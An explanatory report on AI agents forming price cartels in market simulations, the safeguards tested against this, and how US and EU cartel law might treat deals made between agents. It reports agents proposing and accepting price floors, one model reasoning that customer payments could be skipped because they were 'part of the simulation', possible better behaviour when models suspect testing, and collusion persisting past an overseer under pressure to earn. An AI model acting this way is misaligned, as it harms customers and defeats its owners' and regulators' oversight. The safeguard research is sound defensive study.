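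GPT-5.5's record shows why it's risky to infer a model's attitude to the law from one set of games. In April 2026, Andon Labs reported that GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels, although it found no other misconduct by the model. In the five Arena games reported in June, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation. Its knowledge of competition law probably didn't change in between, but its rivals did, and the kind of offers it received may have changed too. With only five games, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

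### Does the behaviour carry over from simulations?

Fable 5 also wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model behaves badly because it believes nobody is real, it may behave better in an actual shop, just as people who bluff and betray each other in a board game don't usually do so at work.

According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models knew that they were in a simulation and competing against other models. Andon Labs' co-founder noted that this differs from a person playing a video game, because it's less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. This difference matters because an agent that colludes only in simulations is harmless only as long as it never mistakes a real shop for one. A real shop looks very much like the Vending-Bench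 simulation to a model that sees only emails and sales figures.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. If it has learned that researchers are watching for cartels, it may decline to form one for that reason. For example, Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion in September, but this doesn't show whether it would have done the same in a market it believed was real. Because suspicion can bias the results in either direction, it is harder to correct for than a bias whose direction is known.

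The set-up probably matters more than what the models suspect. In the Arena, every rival is an agent that reads its email, the agents all have each other's addresses, and no court or customer can punish a cartel. Few real companies would let their pricing software message competitors directly. Agrawal and colleagues point out that algorithms and language models that set prices in the real world usually have some human oversight, which their auction lacked. A real owner would hopefully also give more careful instructions than "do whatever it takes".

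The channel may be the easiest of these differences to overcome. An agent that buys stock needs to write to suppliers, and it can use the same ordinary email account to write to a competing shop. Rival agents can therefore communicate without anyone deciding to let them.

### Agents that trade real goods

The closest thing to a real test is Project Deal, a week-long marketplace that Anthropic ran for its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for a few minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in a shared Slack channel. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

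So unattended agents could communicate with other sellers, with real property at stake. Anthropic doesn't report any attempt to fix prices, but the agents had little reason to try, because most items were for sale only once and goods as different as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls don't compete. Anthropic also notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The week showed that agents can close deals on their own, but it offers almost no evidence about whether they would form cartels.

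Anthropic also secretly ran three more versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold, or to the price once Anthropic took into account that aggressive sellers had asked for more to begin with. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a few words in the instructions greatly changed the results, so an owner's instructions may matter much more in some markets than in others.

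The employees also couldn't reliably tell when they had done badly. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. If people can't see from the outcome that their agent was outbargained, they are unlikely to see that it agreed on a price with a competitor. The "nor knew of it" part of the definition of an uninstructed agreement could therefore be easy to satisfy, even if the owner looks at every sale.

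Anthropic says that letting agents trade without supervision "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world". A few companies nevertheless let agents make ordinary business decisions with real money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Andon Labs has since tested two agents, Luna and Mona, in physical retail, and Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence's news page about the company, *Andon Labs*.

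The agents running these shops don't resemble the ruthless sellers in the Arena. Anthropic reports that the agent in the first phase of Project Vend lost money over time, and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic used a newer model in the second phase, so the first-phase results are weak evidence about current agents. But none of these accounts mentions a competing shop run by another agent, and an agent can't form a cartel without a competitor.

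Larger sellers seem to be moving in the same direction, but more cautiously. *How language model agents reshape price competition* notes that AI vendors now publish blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock, prices and promotions. These agents can prepare a price change, which a human operator then approves. In August 2026, Anthropic said that systems in which agents treat each other as independent peers were "still in their infancy", but it expected real-world contact between agents to increase soon.

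As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of language-model agents making a real price agreement without instructions. The closest real-market evidence concerns older pricing software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three stations after they adopted algorithmic pricing. That software didn't use language models and couldn't send proposals to rivals. Agents have coordinated in harmful ways outside the laboratory, but the incidents in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* involve hacking and malware, not prices.

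The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Few agents so far have had a rival, a way to message it and the freedom to set prices, so there have been few chances for a deal. There have been even fewer chances to notice one, because the messages are stored in the companies' own logs. Human approval of each price wouldn't necessarily expose a deal. An operator asked to approve an increase from $2.50 to $3.00 sees the two prices and perhaps a short justification, but would have to read the agent's messages to learn that a competitor had agreed to the same price that morning.

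## Prohibitions, monitoring and other safeguards

### A rule in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt that forbids deals with competitors. *Institutional AI* reports the largest test of such a rule, using the market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. In one version, the prompt prohibited coordinating output with competitors, specialising in some products while ceding others, and restricting output to raise prices. In another, a program monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Each version had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the products between them, compared with ordinary competition.

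| Version | Mean grade | Runs with the highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written rule only | 3.02 | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 6% |

The written rule made almost no difference on average, but results varied between models. With the rule, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Each average covers only 15 runs, so chance may explain some of this variation.

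This was a hard test for a written rule because the agents had no message channel, and a firm may specialise in a product simply because it can make that product cheaply. An agent would have to recognise its own sensible production plan as a breach. A rule against discussing prices with competitors is much easier to follow, because sending such a message is clearly a breach. It would also settle Fable 5's doubt about whether coordination broke any rules. A written rule may well work better against explicit agreements, but nobody seems to have published a direct test. Vending-Bench Arena doesn't provide one, because Li and colleagues found no instructions for or against collusion in the prompts they could search.

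In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, warning DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was watching had a moderate effect on prices in Fish's silent market. With the prompt that tends to produce high prices, the warning lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price of 1.47. With the prompt that encourages undercutting, the average rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45.

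### Monitoring messages

Agrawal and colleagues tested monitoring and pressure to earn, separately and together, in their auction with five sellers. In the monitored sessions, another language model, the overseer, read all the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences for colluding. If the overseer gave the highest score, all sellers could send only very short messages for the rest of the session.

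In the sessions with pressure, the prompt included a message from the chief executive saying that management was tracking the average price of the seller's closed trades and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned".

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total profit of the sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 450.60 |
| Overseer | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 364.69 |
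| Chief executive's threat | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 377.81 |
| Both | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 449.89 |

Without the threat, the overseer lowered the average price by 4.28, to slightly below the 87.71 of sellers with no channel, so monitoring worked about as well as removing the channel. With the threat, the pressure to earn cancelled this effect, and the overseer lowered the price by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

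A company could easily create the same conflict by accident. The compliance department might install a monitor while the sales department writes a tough margin target into the prompt. Testing the monitor without the margin target would then be falsely reassuring.

A cartel may not explain all of the high prices under pressure. A seller judged on the average price of its closed trades has its own reason to refuse low offers, since a sale at 90 lowers an average of 96. The sellers' profits and margins imply about 23 trades under pressure, compared with 43 without it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that each seller may just have become more reluctant to lower its price. But the coordination scores were very high from the start, so the threat probably encouraged both reluctance and coordination.

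The monitoring condition combined a warning, an overseer and a limit on messages, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Because some coordination continued under monitoring, a company that uses a monitor to catch deals shouldn't assume it will catch them all.

Li and colleagues' work on Arena emails suggests two ways to improve detection. Counting every email flagged by at least one of three classifiers raises the share counted as misaligned from 12.6 to 16.6 percent, but also produces more false alarms. The odds that an agent sent a misaligned email were also 65 percent higher if the recipient had recently sent it one, so replies to suspicious messages deserve closer scrutiny. Since few of these emails were cartel proposals, the pattern may be weaker for messages about prices.

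A company can also monitor its agent's private reasoning. This may reveal intentions that don't appear in the messages, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5's prices stayed above the competitive level even though its reasoning closely matched its pricing.

### Penalties and rewards for reporting

A penalty deters a cartel if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least the extra profit. In the two-lemonade market, the cartel adds 400 to each firm's profit per period. If an authority detects the cartel in 10 percent of periods, the penalty per firm has to be at least 4,000, which is more than the firm's total profit of 3,600 for one period.

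An automatic monitor can use smaller fines because it detects violations far more often. In the *Institutional AI* market, a firm's profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round when the firms divide the products between them. The lowest fine was 35 percent of the round's profit, or 630, which cancels the gain if the firm is fined in about 57 percent of rounds.

The fines didn't stop the behaviour entirely, since the program imposed 427 of them over 90 runs. Its notices also included advice to firms to diversify their production, which is what the researchers' grade measured, so the improvement may come partly from that repeated advice. It's also unclear how much buyers gained, since a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean lower prices.

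*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* measures prices directly. In one version, the regulator subtracted from each firm's profit a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. With the high-price prompt, the average price fell to 1.51, lower than with the warning alone. The agents didn't know about the penalty, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had worked it out. They only saw that high prices earned them less. Real cartel fines usually arrive years later as a lump sum, so an agent would have little chance to learn from them.

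Adding a third seller, which chose random prices around 1.47, had an even larger effect. The two agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the competitive price of about 1.38 for the new market. But that is ordinary competition, and a regulator can't easily create another seller whenever prices look too high.

Competition authorities also reward cartel members that confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how to adapt such leniency programmes to AI agents. It cites the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel. Laboratory experiments on leniency have had mixed results even with people, and no published test seems to have offered language-model agents a reward for reporting a price agreement.

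The July Arena games give some reason for caution about rewarding reports. GPT-5.6 Sol complained about a rival it had undercut, and if management had rewarded such complaints, agents could have used reporting to harm competitors. Leniency also relies on the threat of a fine, which gives an agent told only to earn money no reason to report unless fines reduce the profit it sees.

A simpler idea is to have agents forward any proposal from a rival to their owner, who can then decide whether to contact the authorities. The owner has reason to decide quickly, because only the first company to report can get leniency. Glad stressed this rule in *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech as head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. Employees also have a financial reason to report, since the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January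 2026.

### Reviewing prices before they take effect

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight in a repeated market with two sellers. The overseer either logged the agents' actions without interfering, had them revise a price once, or vetoed prices.

The best method depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, while the revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods. In its notes, it treated the price cap as a limit, and it set prices just below the cap. DeepSeek treated the cap in its notes as a target to undercut, and Claude described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market itself.

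These agents coordinated tacitly, so only some of this carries over to explicit deals. A price check doesn't depend on how the agents arrived at a price, so it could also block one they had agreed on by message, though only after they had made the agreement. It would also be poor at detecting a market division, in which a seller may charge an ordinary price and leave some customers to its rival.

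In a shop owner's market, unlike in a researcher's experiment, nobody knows the competitive price. A cap based on what competitors charge is useless if those competitors are already in a cartel. If several companies used the same cap, their agents would have an obvious price to agree on.

Reviewing messages before they go out looks more promising against explicit deals, because it can stop an offer from reaching the rival. Anto and Vazquez didn't test this, but their results suggest that a company should try any such check on the exact model it plans to use.

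### Closing the channel

Closing the message channel between agents prevents explicit agreements, but it doesn't reliably prevent high prices. The agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without exchanging messages.

Blocking messages also works better before agents have talked than after. The GPT-4 agents and the Exeter students kept prices fairly high even when they could no longer talk. A company that discovers a price agreement should probably also delete the agreed price from the agent's notes and restart it, or the agent may keep charging that price.

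Finding every channel is the harder problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, warns that agents can open new channels while they run, and an ordinary email account is already a channel.

### Choosing the model

In Li and colleagues' study, the share of emails that were misaligned ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent across models, although some models sent as few as 21 emails. Rates varied much more between versions from the same developer than between developers, and stronger models did neither better nor worse, so a company can't rely on a trusted brand or a more capable model.

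Behaviour can also change quickly between versions. It improved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but an automatic update could just as easily make it worse. Companies should therefore repeat their tests whenever the model changes, and include price-fixing proposals from a pretend competitor, since some models accept cartels they would never suggest.

### What a careful company could do now

Official guidance is still fairly general. The Australian report lists algorithmic collusion among the risks when agents with different owners share a marketplace, and divides the controls between the companies and the marketplace operator. A company can govern its own agent but usually can't see its rival's instructions or logs. The operator can set common rules, restrict the form of messages and watch for patterns across all sellers. Competitors could also set the rules jointly, but they would need to avoid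 discussing prices.

US guidance focuses on the company. According to Glad, the Justice Department asks whether compliance staff help deploy AI tools and whether the company has assessed the antitrust risks. He also urges companies to find out what data goes into their pricing tools and where the results go. Both are sensible, but neither specifies what an agent may write to a competitor.

A company could already combine several of the measures below. Their drawbacks are estimates based on how the measures work, because none of these experiments measured how much legitimate communication was lost.

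| Measure | Legitimate communication lost |
|---|---|
| Forbid talk with competitors about prices, output, customers or bids | Very little, if the rule expressly allows ordinary purchases and joint orders |
| Log all messages and have software flag suspicious ones | None directly, but suppliers may share less if they know |
| Hold messages to competitors until a person approves them | Quick deals, such as buying a rival's spare stock the same day |
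| Replace free text with order forms | Explanations, complaints and most haggling |
| Let the agent write only to approved suppliers | Contact with new suppliers until someone approves them |
| Block all contact with competitors | Joint orders, stock trades and shared warnings about bad suppliers |

Blocking contact with rivals can be expensive. In Li and colleagues' example, a shop that couldn't join the pooled order would pay 35 cents more per can. But blocking is the obvious choice for a business that never buys with or from its rivals, because it would lose almost nothing. Other businesses could hold only the messages addressed to competitors and let the agent write freely to established suppliers. Both kinds of business should remove threats and margin targets from the prompt, which doesn't restrict communication.

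A rival's agent can still send a proposal to fix prices. The agent that receives it should refuse in writing and alert its owner. Fable 5 refused to join a cartel but still planned to match the cartel's prices, so the owner should also check what the agent charges afterwards.

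## Whether a deal between two programs is an "agreement" in law

Suppose one shop's agent proposes a minimum price by email, a competing shop's agent accepts, and neither owner reads the exchange until months later. Cartel law applies only if the messages amount to an agreement or, in Europe, to something close to one. No court seems to have decided such a case. The judgments a court would start from are all about people, so it would have to decide how far their wording applies to programs.

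### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and lawyers use "agreement" as shorthand for all three. An agreement requires little formality. *American Tobacco* (1946) concerned cigarette makers that had moved their prices together. When one raised its price, dealers tried to buy from the others at the old price, but the others refused to fill the orders until they had raised their prices too. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find a conspiracy in a course of dealing as well as in an exchange of words, if the circumstances showed a common understanding or "a meeting of minds in an unlawful arrangement".

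*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) deals with the opposite danger, of finding a conspiracy where there was none. Monsanto had stopped supplying Spray-Rite, a wholesaler that sold Monsanto's weedkillers at a discount, after other distributors complained about Spray-Rite's prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a termination didn't prove a conspiracy by themselves. The evidence had to tend to rule out independent action and show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". A footnote adds that a distributor doesn't show such a commitment just by charging the suggested price. The manufacturer must also have sought the distributor's agreement, and the distributor must have communicated that agreement. Spray-Rite still won, partly because another distributor had told Monsanto that it would charge the suggested price.

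In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a complaint by customers of regional telephone companies that had all resisted new entrants and stayed out of one another's territories. The Court reasoned that parallel conduct fits independent business decisions as well as it fits a conspiracy. An agreement can still be "tacit or express". A tacit agreement is a commitment that firms make through conduct instead of words, and it can be unlawful, whereas tacit coordination, which involves no commitment, is lawful.

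Once rivals have agreed on price, little more is needed for a violation of US law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep it from lowering the market price. The US Supreme Court held that price fixing is illegal in itself, however reasonable the price, and that price fixing includes agreeing on a range or putting a floor under the market. According to a footnote, the law applies even if the scheme is "wholly nascent or abortive". Between human sellers, the $2.15 floor would have been unlawful as soon as the others accepted it, even though its proposer broke it almost at once.

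### The European tests

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices". The leading judgment on agreements, *Bayer v Commission* (2000), concerned the heart drug Adalat. Spanish and French wholesalers were exporting it to the United Kingdom, where it cost more, and Bayer stopped filling their orders in full. As the European Court of Justice recounts, the European Commission treated this as an agreement to limit exports and fined Bayer 3 million ecus. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision because the wholesalers had kept trying to export and so had not agreed to limit exports.

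The European Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2004 and restated that an agreement requires "a concurrence of wills between at least two parties". Its form does not matter as long as it faithfully expresses what the parties intend.

A concerted practice requires less than this, since nobody has to promise anything. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), representatives of Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. It also presumes that companies which stay in the market act on what they learned from their rivals, unless they prove otherwise. But the definition still contains a mental element, since the companies must "knowingly" replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

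### Do the messages contain a deal?

The argument that a deal made through messages is an agreement in law rests on three premises: the messages contain an offer and an acceptance, the law judges agreement by what the parties outwardly express, and the agents' words count as those of the companies that deployed them. The third premise depends mainly on company law, but the first can be tested against the messages and the second against court judgments.

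Many of the exchanges in the experiments contain an offer that a rival could accept with one word. In the LessWrong auction, GPT-4o proposed a rotation that specified both asking prices and the winner of each round. The two English-speaking Gemini agents in Neves and Bussmann's market were less specific, agreeing to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents at a time without settling on a final price. The lack of a final price would hardly help them in a US court, because *Socony-Vacuum* covers agreements between rivals to move prices up or down a scale.

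Other exchanges are too vague to count as agreements. The two firms in *Shall We Team Up* that proposed "a reasonable price difference" may have been discussing a strategy without committing to it. Some proposals never receive an answer. A court would have to read each exchange rather than rely on an automatic classifier's label.

For commercial purposes, a text is an offer if the recipient can accept it and both sides can then act on it. This applies even if a model's text is only a likely continuation of its prompt, because businesses already act on program-generated orders without asking whether the program meant them. Agents in several of these markets accepted such offers and acted on them.

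### Does an agreement need minds?

The second premise is harder to defend. Contract law does judge agreement by outward expression, so a seller who signs a contract to deliver ten tonnes of sugar is bound even if they privately hope to get out of it. The exchange of words creates the agreement. Cartel judgments also rely on outward signs, but arguably as evidence of a state of mind, which cannot be observed directly. In *Monsanto*, words and conduct are evidence of a "conscious commitment", and in *Bayer* the expression has to match an intention. If neither agent has such a mental state, and no person knew of the messages, there may be no commitment or intention for the evidence to prove.

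The main objection to treating message deals as agreements is that "conspiracy" has always meant something people do together. It doesn't require any view about whether language models are conscious.

The usual reply is that contract law already accepts deals made by programs. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", a term that covers simple ordering software as well as language models. So if a shop's program orders 500 bottles of water from a supplier's program, the shop can't refuse to pay on the grounds that no person saw the order.

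The reply shows that two programs can make a deal that the law recognises, but it doesn't settle what "conspiracy" means in the Sherman Act, which is a federal statute of 1890, while the Act is state law about business transactions. Section 14 also removes only one defence, that no human was involved, and leaves other law to decide whether a valid contract exists. The two areas of law also protect different people. Contract law holds the shop to its order largely because the supplier relied on it. Cartel members have no such claim, since no court would enforce their deal, and the people who need protection are the customers, who never saw the messages.

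The consequences differ too. A party can breach a contract without fault and usually owes only compensation. Under the Sherman Act, a price-fixing conspiracy is a crime, and a private claimant receives three times its loss. Spray-Rite's jury award of $3.5 million, for example, became $10.5 million.

Still, the reply has some force in civil cases. The Sherman Act lists "contract" first, before "combination" and "conspiracy". Courts look for an agreement under all three words, so a claimant couldn't win simply by choosing the easiest one. But if two programs can agree on the price one shop pays another for 500 bottles, it is odd to say they can't agree on what both shops will charge for them. A company that collects money under its agent's contracts is also in a weak position to argue that the agent can't make agreements.

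*Monsanto* and *Twombly* refer to minds in order to distinguish joint action from independent action, so that firms don't face liability for sensible decisions that happen to match. An exchange such as "I'll charge $2.50 if you do" followed by "agreed" is joint on its face, whether people or programs wrote it.

*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) gives this argument an economic basis. Sethi argues that the law tolerates tacit coordination for two practical reasons. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, and courts have no good remedy because they can't order a firm to ignore its rivals' public prices. In Sethi's view, pricing algorithms remove both problems, since experts can test them and courts can forbid particular features. Even coordination without messages or shared intent could then be unlawful.

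Courts haven't generally accepted this, and a judge might reasonably say that it changes the meaning of "agreement". But deals made through messages require much less of the theory. The messages are direct evidence, and a court can order a company to stop its agent from discussing prices with competitors. Such an order wouldn't harm customers. These deals therefore lack both features that Sethi thinks excuse tacit coordination.

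In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, whereas a civil violation can rest on anticompetitive effects. Glad finds that intent in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, and asks whether someone knowingly used the system to do what they couldn't lawfully do directly. Nobody has done that if the programs truly reached an agreement without instruction. EU law also separates fault from the existence of an agreement, because the Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A judge who worries about punishing blameless companies can address that at the penalty stage, without ruling that there was no agreement.

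### Is there a gap in the law?

Many lawyers and economists think that cartel law can't reach coordination between programs. Much of this debate goes back to the competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. According to a summary by Appel (2024), they expect algorithms to allow collusion that escapes section 1 of the Sherman Act because it technically isn't an "agreement". Sethi lists others with similar worries, including Salil Mehra and Michal Gal. Mehra described the agreement requirement in 2016 as a crack in the Act, and Gal expects the current reading of "agreement" to miss many harmful cases.

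The scenarios behind this debate mostly leave out uninstructed agreements between programs. In Ezrachi and Stucke's "Messenger" scenario, people agree to fix prices and use algorithms to carry out the deal. In their "Digital Eye" scenario, separate programs learn on their own that coordination is profitable, perhaps without any human intending it. In an uninstructed agreement, the programs exchange promises, as the people do in "Messenger", but no human intends the deal, as in "Digital Eye". A scholar could consistently hold that section 1 does not cover programs that learn to coordinate without communicating, but does cover programs that promise each other a price.

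Recent work on language models often overlooks this difference. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, warns that agents seeking to maximise rewards can coordinate in ways that get around conventional antitrust rules. Neves and Bussmann write that purely automated collusion is hard to address under current law. Both warnings are well founded for agents that only watch prices, but less convincing for agents like the Gemini pair, which explicitly discussed colluding.

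The speaker interviewed in Mondaq's *Regulators Consider a New Theory on Algorithmic Coordination* raises the concern that section 1 of the Sherman Act targets conspiracies, while agents could let companies dispense with human decision-making. This concern applies to deals made through messages. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, offers an answer in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, pointing out that the Act requires an agreement but "does not specify who must do the agreeing". That is true of the text, but Hovenkamp is discussing software that manages a cartel among businesses that have each agreed to take part. The statute's silence permits, but does not require, treating a deal between two programs as an agreement when their owners know nothing about it.

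For civil claims, the better argument is that existing law already covers a deal between two programs if their messages contain a clear offer and acceptance. No court has ruled on this yet, so it is uncertain whether one would agree.

### Five hard cases

The table gives the likely answers if the agents' messages and decisions count as the companies' own.

| What happens | United States | European Union |
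|---|---|---|
| An agent accepts a price floor while planning to undercut it | Agreement, with some doubt if there are only two sellers | Agreement |
| A rival's agent ignores a proposal but then charges the proposed price | Agreement only if acceptance best explains the price | Probably a concerted practice |
| Agents match prices on a public board | No agreement | Neither |
| Two rivals run the same model | No agreement without a shared plan or pooled data | Neither, with the same exceptions |
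| An agent refuses a proposal | No agreement, but perhaps another offence by the proposer | Neither |

Courts rarely let human cartel members off because they secretly planned to cheat, since cheating is a normal part of cartels. This makes it harder to argue that there was no meeting of wills when an agent accepts a price floor while planning to undercut it. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict even though resale prices didn't stabilise and, as it noted, distributors may have broken their promises. EU courts likewise treat a member that undercuts the others as a participant exploiting the cartel.

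The doubt in US law comes from federal cases holding that a person can't conspire with a government informer who only pretends to agree, because that leaves only one real conspirator. If one of two sellers never meant to charge the floor price, its lawyers could try the same argument. With three sellers it wouldn't help much, since the other two would still have an agreement. Agents make the argument easier to raise, because their private reasoning may contain the plan to cheat. But the company would have to prove that its agent deceived a competitor to take its customers, and a court may well prefer the simpler rule that accepting a deal counts as agreeing to it, whatever the agent intended.

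A rival that says nothing and then charges the proposed price is the hardest of the five. The *Monsanto* footnote requires the acceptance to be communicated, although it concerns manufacturers and distributors. The older *Interstate Circuit* (1939) points the other way. Film distributors each received the same letter, which named all of them and asked for minimum ticket prices at certain cinemas. They then imposed such terms, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy without proof that they had agreed in words. The Court held that knowing of the invitation to act together and going along with it was enough.

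The price therefore points to acceptance only if nothing else would explain it. In the two-lemonade market, a firm whose rival charges 8 earns the most in that round by charging 6.5. Suppose that both agents charge 6, one proposes 8, and both charge exactly 8 in the next round. That jump is hard to explain unless the silent agent accepted. If its price instead rises slowly to 7 over several hundred rounds, the proposal may not be the cause, because GPT-4 agents without a message channel did the same.

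EU law is harsher on the silent rival. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. The sending of the message didn't by itself prove that an agency knew of it. It will often be easy to prove that a language-model agent received a message, since logs record which messages entered its prompt. Whether this makes the company aware of the message again depends on whether the agent's reading counts as the company's act.

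Agents that match prices on a public board, as Anthropic's agents did after the company closed their private channel, make no promises. Under *Twombly*, matching prices this way is lawful even if the prices are high, and without contact between the firms it isn't a concerted practice either. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the same position but warns that the line between parallel conduct and illegal price signalling is hard to draw. One useful test is whether the post offers customers anything. A price they can buy at now gives them information they need, but a post saying "moving to $3 on Friday if others do" is a message to rivals, even on a public board.

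Sethi would go further and have courts test the programs in a simulation for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. Tran and Yu ran something close to this test when they forced price cuts, and hardly any untrained agent punished the cuts. Many agents that charge high prices without exchanging messages might therefore escape liability even under Sethi's rule.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also challenge unfair methods of competition under its own statute. In its case against Amazon, a court allowed a claim about a pricing algorithm to proceed without an agreement, but Duane Morris notes that the allegations included an anticompetitive intent or purpose. Such intent or purpose would be difficult to show for an owner who had only asked its program for profit.

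Two rivals don't make an agreement merely by running the same model, any more than they would by buying the same accounting software. According to Sethi, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) treated competitors' use of one price-recommendation service as no more than conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

The answer can change if the model passes information from one firm to the other. Most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to Glad. If competitors feed confidential prices into a model, knowing that their data will shape the advice that the others receive and follow, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. Glad says that such cases depend on an agreement among the competitors themselves. Fish and colleagues ruled out this route in their silent market, because the provider excluded their queries from training.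 Regulators tried to close it in a 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement allows the company to use only rental data that is at least twelve months old.

Jain and Kiran want regulators to clarify when similar prompts create a risk of liability. Under the existing tests, similarity alone shouldn't be enough for liability. Two owners who independently write "maximise profit" haven't made an agreement, but owners who choose a prompt together because it leads to high prices probably have.

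Two businesses can form a cartel through agents that exchange promises, even if both agents are copies of one model. One model talking to itself might not count as a meeting of minds, but the parties to the cartel are the businesses, which have separate owners and profits. Similarly, two companies that hired the same lawyer to negotiate on behalf of both would not escape the law because she was one person.

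If a rival refuses a proposal, section 1 doesn't apply, because it covers conspiracies and not attempts. The proposer may still be liable. In *United States v. American Airlines* (1984), the airline's president telephoned the head of Braniff, a competitor, and suggested that both raise fares by 20 percent. Braniff's head refused and gave a recording of the call to the government. An appeals court held that the proposal could amount to attempted monopolisation under section 2, since the two airlines together dominated traffic at Dallas–Fort Worth. That offence requires a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success, so it would rarely fit a small seller whose agent made an offer on its own. The FTC can also act against invitations to collude, even if nobody accepts them.

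Agents have already issued invitations to collude outside the laboratory. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, quotes a public post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent urged others to join or form a cartel and wrote, "I'm starting one." If such a post includes no price, output or customers, other agents have very little to accept. Readers also can't tell from a post whether a person told the agent to write it.

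A refusal protects the recipient best if the recipient's later prices are consistent with it. An agent that refuses to join a cartel and then matches the cartel's prices, as Claude Fable 5 planned to, would probably stay within US law, but this would be riskier in the EU. A written refusal is evidence that the company distanced itself from the cartel, but the agent has still learned its rivals' plans, and charging the cartel price afterwards would suggest that it had used them.

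### What the messages prove

In a case about silent coordination, the claimant has to show that matching prices came from an agreement and not from rivals watching one another. That usually requires indirect evidence, such as simultaneous price changes with no other apparent reason. A written offer and acceptance make most of that evidence unnecessary. *Twombly* quotes an earlier decision that gives a written agreement as an example of the specific fact a complaint needs.

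Agents also leave better records than most human conspirators. Glad expects the paper trail to grow, because every automated bid and every query to a pricing assistant leaves a timestamped entry. A message between rivals is normally stored in at least two companies' systems, so one company can't destroy all the evidence by deleting its own copy. If the companies keep the prompts and the model version, an expert could also run a test that is impossible with a human sales manager: rerun the agent many times from just before it read a proposal, with and without the proposal, and compare the prices. The test won't always be available, since the developer may have withdrawn the model, but it could help in the case of the silent rival.

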